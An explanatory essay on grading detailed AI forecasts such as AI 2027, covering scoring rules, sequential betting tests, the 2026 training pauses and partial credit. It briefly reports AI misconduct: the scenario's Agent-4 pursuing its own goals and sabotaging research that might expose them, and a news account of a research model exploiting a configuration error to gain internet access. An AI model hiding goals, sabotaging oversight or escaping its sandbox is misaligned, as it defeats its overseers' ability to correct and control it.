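# Whether a laboratory's rapid capability gains can make an earlier detailed AI forecast obsolete

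## What does a detailed AI forecast commit its authors to?

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of ability and what will follow. Some publish only a date or a probability. Others write a scenario forecast, which is a story of one possible future, with dates and many specific events. A prominent example is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company until December 2027, when the company has artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

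The scenario runs to 2030 and beyond, so not all of it could be checked quickly. Its authors have kept comparing it with events, and so far they have judged progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario. If one leading developer's pace of progress then doubled, that could support the old forecast or make it obsolete, depending on what the forecasters originally claimed.

### The scenario and its authors

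The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a shorter forecast of the same kind, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. He left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, worked with him full time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

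In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland described how the forecast was written. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team started from the present and wrote what they thought would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

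Their fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its AI systems mainly to help with AI research, so each system speeds up development of the next one. The authors measure this speed-up with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they assume supply about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so making algorithmic progress four times as fast only about doubles the overall pace. The main dates below come from the scenario and from a short summary by the AI Futures Project.

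| Date in the story | Milestone | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable agents that can operate a computer | not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding system that needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding work, faster and cheaply | 4 |
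| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all cognitive research tasks | 25 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human one | 250 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

The scenario also includes political events. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which tightens the race. By September, the newest system, Agent-4, has its own goals and is sabotaging research that might expose them. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings, depending on the vote. In one, the committee votes to keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company reverts to a more transparent design, and a small group of people ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence.

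The authors did not trust all of these dates equally. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, an effect nobody had observed at such a scale. They thought the progress they placed in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, which, taken literally, means it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

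### A story, a set of beliefs and a model

People use the name AI 2027 for three things: the scenario just described, the authors' personal probability distributions, and the quantitative models they published as supplements. A criticism of one may not apply to the others.

The team's models already differed widely from Lifland's own beliefs in April 2025. Two versions of its timelines model put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2027 and 2028, while Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put it at 2030. He explains in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that he gave some weight to the chance that the model was flawed or lacked important factors, and some to other ways of estimating. He then added a year to reach his median of 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range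 of human cognitive work.

The models informed parts of the story, but the team did not derive the story from them. The computing figures went more or less straight into the text, and the takeoff forecast, which covers the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence, helped to space the later milestones. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and Lifland told AXRP that these forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. An error in the timelines model therefore removes one of the reasons for believing in 2027, but it does not automatically invalidate the date, because the date did not come from the model.

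### Why the most likely year was not the expected year

A forecaster can summarize a spread of possible dates by its mode, the single most likely date, or by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The two coincide when the spread is symmetrical, but this is rare for big projects, since many things can delay them and few can speed them up much.

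Suppose a builder gives these chances for finishing a kitchen: 25% in June, 20% in July, 15% in August, 12% in September, 10% in October, 8% in November and 10% later. June is the most likely month, or the mode. The chance of finishing by the end of July is only 45%, and it passes 50% during August, so the median is August. A customer who hears "most likely June" in March and "even odds by August" in April may think the job has slipped by two months, even though the builder's forecast has not changed.

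When the AI 2027 team published its scenario, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because it would be annoying to change. The other members had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they expected perhaps a fifth of possible futures to move as fast or faster. But on the scenario's front page, the team calls it their "best guess". Both descriptions can be true if the forecast is skewed so that the most likely year comes before the median, but a reader who saw only the front page would have come away with too much confidence in the date.

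In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecast's dates had moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". According to TechCentral.ie, the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", with superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the team's old mode with the output of a new model with every parameter set to its median value. That output is neither a mode nor a median, and it can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulated dates. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Several journalists took the default figures on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view,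 but those figures used Lifland's parameters.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a slip of about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead adds another year. Mixing up the authors distorts the change more. Lifland's median had moved by about three and a half years, to January 2035, but measuring from 2027 to that date gives a slip of more than seven years. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. The authors conceded that they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they added that they had written to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any error.

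### What a wrong detail proves

A vague forecast such as "AI will be very important in the coming years" is hard to prove wrong because it fits almost any outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues made concrete predictions instead, writing that these make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right". They forecast scores that anyone can look up, for instance that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

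A forecast this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it makes twenty independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. The forecaster should expect two errors, so a critic who finds two hasn't shown that the probabilities were wrong. Six or more errors would suggest that the probabilities were too high, because that many would occur only about 1% of the time if they were right.

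The claims in a scenario are not independent. If progress is slower than forecast, a dozen dates will slip together, and treating them as twelve separate failures counts one mistake twelve times. A dozen hits are likewise weaker evidence of foresight than twelve independent hits would be. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, partly avoids this problem by judging the overall pace, which it put at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

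In his AXRP interview, Lifland pointed out that a story built from the likeliest course each month can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer working this way will always leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%, so the resulting story is less likely than not. The team therefore included some events they knew were individually improbable, and Lifland thought in hindsight that they should have included more. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story, since the team had to choose some goals and any specific choice would have been improbable.

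Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like" got some details wrong but was largely right about the general picture. It expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted did not arrive. Alexander, who lists these errors, still called the piece a basically reasonable history of the four years after it. He was on Kokotajlo's team by then, so he was not a neutral judge, but the forecast did predict models that reason step by step in text and training runs costing $100 million, before ChatGPT existed.

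A false claim harms a scenario when the rest of the scenario depends on it. One can test for this by removing the claim and seeing what still follows. Without the 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026, or the 6–4 committee vote, the story would go on much as before. In a footnote about a defence contract, the authors say they chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness". But the scenario does depend on the claim that AI systems greatly speed up AI research, because without it there is no route from the coders of March 2027 to the superintelligence of December.

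Some claims fall in between. The authors have Agent-3 reason in dense numerical vectors that humans cannot read. They allow that something else could play the same role, but say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English at that stage. The claim affects how dangerous the story is, but not when its events happen.

Forecasters could abuse this distinction by deciding which claims were central after seeing which ones failed. The AI Futures Project makes that harder by publishing a list of takeaways, the first of which is "By 2027, we may automate AI R&D". But the word "may" means that nothing that happens by 2027 could contradict it. The most important claims are the hardest to disprove. Easily checked claims, such as the OSWorld score, matter mainly as indicators of how fast AI is progressing.

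### Five words for a forecast in trouble

People say that a forecast has "failed" or "aged badly" when they mean quite different things. Five narrower words help:

- Refuted: events have ruled the forecast out, whatever comes later, as rain on Saturday morning does to a forecast of a dry Saturday.
- Disconfirmed: the evidence has made the forecast less credible than a stated rival without ruling it out, as dark clouds on Friday night favour the neighbour who said it would rain.
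- Superseded: a better-informed forecast has replaced it, whether or not it was wrong, as Friday's forecast for Saturday replaces Monday's.
- Void: a condition it depended on did not hold, so it went untested, as when a builder promises a roof four weeks after the permit arrives and the council refuses the permit.
- Obsolete: it is no longer fit to base decisions on, for any of the reasons above or because nobody can run its tests any more, as when a schedule counts bricks laid and the builder has switched to ready-made panels.

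Parts of the same publication can differ in status. The authors' later medians have superseded those of April 2025, and a specific score predicted for mid-2025 can be refuted while the wider scenario remains open. The takeoff forecast may become void, because Kokotajlo and colleagues made its probabilities conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If that month passes without one, those probabilities will go untested, though the authors did say in advance that a later coder would also mean slower progress from there to superintelligence.

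## Can a forecast be shown wrong before its end date?

Whether a forecast can be shown wrong years before its end date, or only on the last day, depends mostly on how the forecaster words the deadline.

### What a deadline rules out

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If we set aside "probably" and read the forecast as "by the end of 2027", it comes true early if a company reaches the milestone in June, but it is still open if no company has reached it by November. Nothing that happens before the deadline can strictly refute a claim that something will happen by then.

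A claim of the form "no X before 2035" can be refuted early, but it cannot be confirmed until 2035. For example, if a sceptic says that no company will replace all its programmers with AI before 2035, a single company doing so in 2029 would refute the claim six years early.

This asymmetry distorts any count of hits and misses made before the deadline. Suppose one forecaster lists ten inventions that will exist by 2035, and a sceptic replies that none of them will. If three exist by 2030, the forecaster has been right and the sceptic wrong in every case settled so far. But the other seven cases are still open, and the sceptic may turn out to be right about all of them.

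Whether a forecast can be shown wrong before its end date can depend on a single preposition. Kokotajlo's old forecast about the board game Diplomacy came true early if it meant "by 2025", but it was already wrong in 2022 if it meant "in 2025".

A forecast that dates each step, as *AI 2027* does, can be shown wrong at any step. If April 2027 comes without the superhuman coder, the prediction for March was wrong, though superintelligence in December remains possible. If the coder arrives in September, the remaining steps would have to take three months instead of nine to meet the December date.

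A plain "by" claim can also become hopeless early if it depends on something slow. If a forecaster says a particular data centre will be running by the end of 2027, and nobody has started building it by that autumn, few people would wait until December to call the forecast wrong. But they would be relying on a second claim, about how long construction takes, which could be wrong.

### Why no outcome contradicts a probability

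Forecasters rarely state their predictions as certain. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. An arrival in either 2027 or 2040 would not contradict that forecast.

Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must rule something out, discussed the difficulty of refuting claims about probability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. A fair die can show six a hundred times in a row. This is extremely unlikely but possible, so strictly speaking no run of throws refutes the hypothesis that the die is fair. Popper proposed a rule that scientists should treat extremely improbable results as if the theory forbade them, provided they can reproduce those results.

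The rule gives AI forecasters little help with a single surprise, because they cannot rerun 2027 the way a physicist can throw a die again. In November 2026, for example, an outside estimate of progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, implied a speed-up that even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. That result counts against the model but does not prove it wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

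One way out is to grade forecasts by degree. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Write *p* for the probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, give the two best-known rules in a form where lower scores are better:

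- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: −log(|1 − *y* − *p*|), which comes to −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not

A forecaster who gives 70% to an event gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty more heavily. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that never happens scores 0.98 on the Brier rule, close to its worst value of 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic rule, using natural logarithms. A forecast of 100% would get an infinite penalty on the logarithmic rule.

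Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100%, they expect a worse score of 0.30. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the absolute difference between *p* and *y* as an example of a natural-looking rule that isn't proper. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects an error of 0.42 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

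A score means little on its own, because some events are much harder to forecast than others. A Brier score of 0.2 would be terrible for forecasts of sunrise but might be excellent for forecasts of AI milestones. Evaluators therefore usually compare a forecaster with a rival who forecast the same events. One way is to use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the rival gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the forecaster gave to it. If the forecaster gave a milestone 80%, the rival gave it 40%, and it does not arrive, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in the rival's favour. If it does arrive, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which favours the forecaster. Comparing logarithmic scores gives the same information, because the difference between the two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of this ratio.

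### Checking a forecast again and again

People check a forecast for 2030 every few months before then, which makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. A test at the 5% level should reject a sound forecast one time in twenty, but only if the tester decides in advance how much data to collect. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result has several chances of a false alarm. In one simulation with 600 rounds of forecasts, Henzi and Ziegel let the tester stop after 150, 300 or 450 rounds. The false alarm rate was 12% instead of 5%, and in other runs it reached 15%.

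The same problem affects tests of calibration, which check whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that the classical tests need a fixed evaluation period, and propose tests that do not.

A tester can compare two forecasts through a series of imaginary bets. The tester chooses a rival forecast before the results come in and starts with one imaginary pound. After each event, the tester multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the rival forecast divided by its probability under the original. If the total ever reaches £20, the tester rejects the original forecast.

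These bets are fair if the forecaster's probabilities are right. Call the forecaster's probability *p* and the rival's *q*. The money grows or shrinks by a factor of *q*/*p* with probability *p*, and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*. The average factor is therefore

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets by choosing when to stop, so a tester who plans to stop at 20 pounds will on average end up with no more than the original pound. If the chance of reaching 20 were greater than 1 in 20, that average would be greater than 20 × 1/20 = 1. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester looks. The general result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939: if a sum starts at 1, never goes negative and has no expected gain, its chance of ever reaching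 1/α is at most α.

Suppose two forecasters, one who expects fast AI progress and one who expects slow progress, each state the chance that the next AI milestone will arrive on time, and do this every six months for three years.

| Check | Fast forecaster | Slow rival | Arrived on time? | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, year 1 | 80% | 40% | No | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| December, year 1 | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.57 | 1.7 |
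| June, year 2 | 80% | 30% | No | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| December, year 2 | 75% | 40% | No | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| June, year 3 | 70% | 35% | Yes | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| December, year 3 | 85% | 40% | No | 4.0 | 28.8 |

After two years the total is 14.4. A tester who rejects the fast forecast at that level accepts a false alarm rate of up to 1 in 14.4, or about 7%. The next milestone arrives on time and halves the total, which doesn't pass 20 until the last check. The fast forecaster also has the worst average Brier score: 0.46, compared with 0.23 for the rival and 0.25 for anyone who said 50% every time.

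These results count against the fast forecaster's probabilities but do not refute them, because the forecaster gave such a run some chance of happening. The results also do not prove the slow forecaster right. In hindsight, a forecaster who had given a probability of one in three at every check would have done slightly better than either.

A test that lets researchers check the data as often as they like needs more evidence than one with a fixed end. Henzi and Ziegel found in simulations that such tests had less statistical power, but both kinds of test led to largely the same conclusions when they compared rain forecasts for four European airports.

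### Too few events, and too many rivals

The airport data covered ten years of daily weather, and AI forecasters have no comparable record. Choe and Ramdas compared two sources of baseball forecasts, the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas betting odds, over 25,165 games. The betting odds were better on average, but it took about 10,000 games to show it.

Those two sources were hard to separate because they mostly gave similar probabilities. Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 80% and a rival keeps saying 30%. If the rival is right, the total reaches 20 in about five events. If the forecaster says 50% and the rival is right to say 60%, it takes about 150. A handful of milestones can therefore be enough to test an AI forecast, but only where the forecaster and the rival strongly disagree.

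Because milestones tend to slip together, the grader also needs new odds after each one. If the superhuman coder fails to arrive in March 2027, the original probability of a superhuman AI researcher in August is too high. The forecasters in the invented example state new odds every half-year. For a published forecast, the grader can get new odds from a simulation model by keeping only the simulated futures that match events so far. Lifland and colleagues filtered their model this way in November 2026, although they did it to make a new forecast.

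The rival forecast must also be made before the results are known. Afterwards, anyone can invent one that gave 100% to everything that happened. In the example above, such a forecast would have turned £1 into more than £1,300 without any skill. Lifland's median of 2030 for a superhuman coder dates from April 2025, so it could serve as a fair rival to the 2027 story if he also supplied the odds he gave at the time to each earlier year.

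Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step, so even a valid rejection shows only that the rival was better at at least one step. Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better on average, which is closer to what most readers want to know.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Events can show a forecast wrong only if the forecast's assumptions held. For a time, the AI Futures Project's published materials implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of its members were assuming there would be none. In August 2026 the team decided that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a looser condition.

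If a horse does not run, bookmakers call off the bet and return the customer's stake. Henzi and Ziegel similarly multiply the total by 1 when a forecast's condition does not hold, which leaves the total unchanged. But they require everyone to know at the time of the forecast whether the condition holds, and in November 2026 nobody knew whether companies would slow down in 2027. If the forecasters decide afterwards whether there was a slowdown, they can blame any miss on it, so they would need to say beforehand how long a delay counts as substantial.

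Calling off bets when companies slow down also skews the record if they slow down because progress is fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely if no company slows down, but companies slow down in 80% of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have slow progress and 10 have fast progress without companies slowing down. A grader who counts just those 60 finds fast progress in one sixth of them. A forecaster who correctly gave fast progress a 50% chance, assuming no company slowed down, would appear to have greatly overestimated its likelihood.

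### Were the pauses of 2026 big enough to matter?

OpenAI suspended training of its powerful models for two weeks in the summer, according to Profile.ru's Russian news report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Smaller training runs continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

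Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. The delay did not halt research, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported for Axios that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable.

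These slowdowns were deliberate, but less clearly substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead judges the pause by how much it delays dangerous capabilities. His team's model gives a median delay of only two or three days, with research continuing in the meantime, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, since Anthropic might lose its lead in six weeks even if the pause barely changes when somebody reaches those capabilities.

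The waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the rapid progress. Lifland estimates that it would then delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, the median delay would be about two months for the superhuman AI researcher and three and a half to five months for the AI that can automate white-collar work.

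These estimates come from the forecasters' own model, so if the model is wrong about how AI progress works, it may be wrong about the pauses too. A cruder calculation doesn't depend on the model. A pause should delay progress by no more than its own length, unless it does lasting damage, for instance because staff leave. Anthropic's postponement therefore delays progress by at most about six weeks if training starts in January as planned. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, plus whatever time the company lost by holding back its largest run for longer.

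That is too little to void the November forecast. Its window is a year long, so a six-week delay would affect whether it came true only if the superhuman AI researcher arrived early in 2028. The August condition, "as fast as is technically feasible", is stricter. It makes more sense to read the August forecasts as estimates of when the milestones would arrive without a slowdown, and then to allow for the delay, because the condition taken literally excludes any pause and the forecasts would already be void.

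### Can a grader subtract the paused months?

A six-week pause matters more for a scenario that dates events to the month. If a superhuman coder arrived in late April 2027, it would be later than *AI 2027* predicts, but a defender of the scenario could attribute the whole delay to the pause.

The obvious way to correct for a pause is to subtract it from the elapsed time. Suppose a forecast allows 12 months for progress that takes 14, and the leading company paused for six weeks during that time. The raw pace multiplier, meaning actual speed divided by forecast speed, is 12/14, or 0.86. Subtracting all six weeks raises it to 0.95, while subtracting the two or three days in Lifland's estimate leaves it at 0.86. The correction depends almost entirely on how much work the grader thinks the pause stopped.

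Outsiders may not know the dates on which training starts or restarts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risks. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A grader who stopped the forecast's clock in September would therefore have learned three weeks late that it should be restarted.

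Some slowdowns have no clear start or end, so they can't be subtracted the way a month-long pause can. For example, OpenAI expects its new monitoring to need extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Profile.ru. That could slow research a little every day.

Delayed releases cause a different error. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also held back new frontier models from the general public. Tech Trenches recounts that the company had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anyone who grades a forecast by public models would date Mythos's capabilities four months too late. For a claim about what AI can do, the grader should use the date when the company had the model, if that date is available.

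Correction is still useful. A grader can publish the raw figure alongside the corrected ones and, before the next milestone is due, choose a rule for handling paused time.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can itself be a reason for slowing down. In his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", the sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can affect whether it comes true. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He also noted the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. An AI forecast with a date of 2027 might make companies race harder for fear of their rivals, or it might persuade them to stop.

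The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 whether a public prediction can be correct if people react to it. They showed that a prediction that accounts for the reaction can be correct, as long as the outcome stays within limits and small changes in the prediction cause only small changes in the outcome.

Suppose a milestone will arrive in 12 months if nobody publishes a forecast. A public forecast of less than 24 months alarms companies, and they delay the milestone by half the difference between the forecast and 24 months. If the forecaster publishes the private estimate of 12 months, companies delay the milestone by six months, and it arrives after 18. If the forecaster publishes 16 months, they delay it by four, and it arrives after 16, as predicted.

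Sudden reactions to a public forecast can make it impossible for the forecast to be right. Suppose the government stops all training for two years if the forecast is under 18 months, and otherwise does nothing. If the predicted capability arrives after 36 months when the forecast is under 18 months, and after 12 months when it is 18 months or longer, then every public forecast is wrong.

The betting test still works when people react to a forecast. Choe and Ramdas allow the outcome to depend on the published forecasts in any way, even if someone is deliberately trying to make them fail. An unconditional forecast that prevents its own fulfilment therefore counts as a miss. Although this is fair for a prediction, it is harsh for a warning, which is what Lifland and colleagues intended. Their forecast assumes no slowdown, and in the same post they call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow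 down. If companies do so for long enough, the forecast will be void and nobody will find out whether it was right.

The pauses of 2026 were not a response to that post. Both of OpenAI's pauses came before it, and Anthropic had disclosed its delay in its prospectus on 26 October, two weeks before the post. But the speed of AI progress did influence Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's rapid advance since about the summer was one of two things that had convinced him to slow down.

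## How should a partly reached milestone be counted?

To apply a scoring rule, a grader must record whether each milestone happened, but developers often reach an AI milestone only in part. A test score may rise most of the way to the predicted level by the deadline, or a system may meet three of four conditions. The grader then has to decide how much credit to give, and the usual methods give very different answers.

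### Four grades for the same result

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose the best time horizon is 1 hour at the start of January, and a forecaster predicts 16 hours by the end of December. That would take four doublings, one every three months. At the end of December, the best model has reached only 4 hours.

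| Method | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 4 hours is less than 16 | 0% |
| Half credit | Right direction, threshold not reached | 50% |
| Distance covered, in hours | 3 of the 15 extra hours | 20% |
| Distance covered, in doublings | 2 of the 4 doublings | 50% |
| Time against schedule | The forecast reached 4 hours at the end of June | Six months behind |

All-or-nothing grading gives a forecaster credit only if AI systems reach the predicted level on time. It leaves little to argue about, but 1 hour and 15 hours would both have scored zero. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions this way. By September 2026, the website's editors had settled five of their 11 forecasts and counted one hit, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. One of the four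 misses was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which would have been a miss whether the true share was 89% or zero. Forecasters can game this method by making only safe predictions. The editors also skew the results by picking the "loudest" predictions, so their 20% hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

Half credit rewards forecasters for being roughly right. But they can exploit it by attaching several conditions to each prediction, so that at least one is likely to come true, and a lenient grader can give half credit to predictions that missed. In the example, the grader has to decide whether 4 hours is close enough to 16 to earn any credit.

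Measuring the distance covered avoids that decision, but the result depends on the scale and the starting point. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). That is 19% of the way to the target if measured from 72%, but 88% if measured from zero, so a forecaster who wants a good grade has a reason to measure from zero.

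If a forecast gets the speed of progress wrong, the gap between predicted and actual dates grows over time, even when the error about speed stays the same. In the example, progress is six months behind after one year and will be 12 months behind after two if it continues at the same speed. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time avoids this problem. The models took 12 months to make the progress the forecaster expected in six, so the pace multiplier is 6/12, or 0.5, and at the same speed it will still be 0.5 a year later.

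This method requires a forecast that dates every level along the way. A forecaster who published only the endpoint can later claim to have expected a slow start. If the forecast had reached 4 hours at the end of October instead of June, the multiplier would be 10/12, or 0.83.

### What half credit does to a track record

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. It counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48% (33/69) if partials count for nothing and 57% (39.5/69) if each counts as half a hit.

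The gap is much wider for the ten predictions from 2025, of which two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. The success rate is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial counts as zero, half a point or a full point. In the seven earlier editions, only eight of the 59 predictions were partials.

The authors call a prediction partial if it was right about the direction but failed a particular condition. The event may have been the wrong size, a different company may have been responsible, or a quantity may have approached a threshold without crossing it. Because the authors are grading their own predictions, they advise readers to be suspicious of partials, and they publish a reason for every verdict.

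Under these rules, a prediction can get no credit if the event happens late. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls. They accept such results because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". But someone who wants to know how fast AI is progressing needs to distinguish an event that happens a year late from one that never happens.

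Half credit also makes the Brier score reward misleading probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 20% chance of a full hit, a 50% chance of a partial and a 30% chance of a miss, the same proportions as in the 2025 predictions. If the grader sets *y* to 0.5 for a partial, the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating 45%, the average credit. A reader would take that to mean a 45% chance of reaching the milestone, when the forecaster believes it is 20%.

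### Grading the first year of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario in February 2026, using events up to the end of 2025. They estimated pace multipliers for its 15 numerical predictions, with a headline figure of about 0.65.

| Measure | Result compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 74.5% instead of 85% |
| Time horizon for coding, at 80% success | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
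| OpenAI's annualized revenue | About $20 billion instead of $18 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | October 2025 instead of June |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Behind |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

OpenAI's valuation shows how much the grading method matters. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October, so the rise took at least twice as long as predicted. But the full predicted rise had happened by the end of the year, so a grader who measured only its size at that point would have counted the milestone as fully met.

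The time horizon has two results because there are two forecast curves. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace on the team's originally published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also used their April 2025 model to draw a typical curve that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, and progress ran at 1.04 of the pace on that curve. To judge what the team told the public, a grader should use the published graph, error included. The other curve is a better test of whether the model works.

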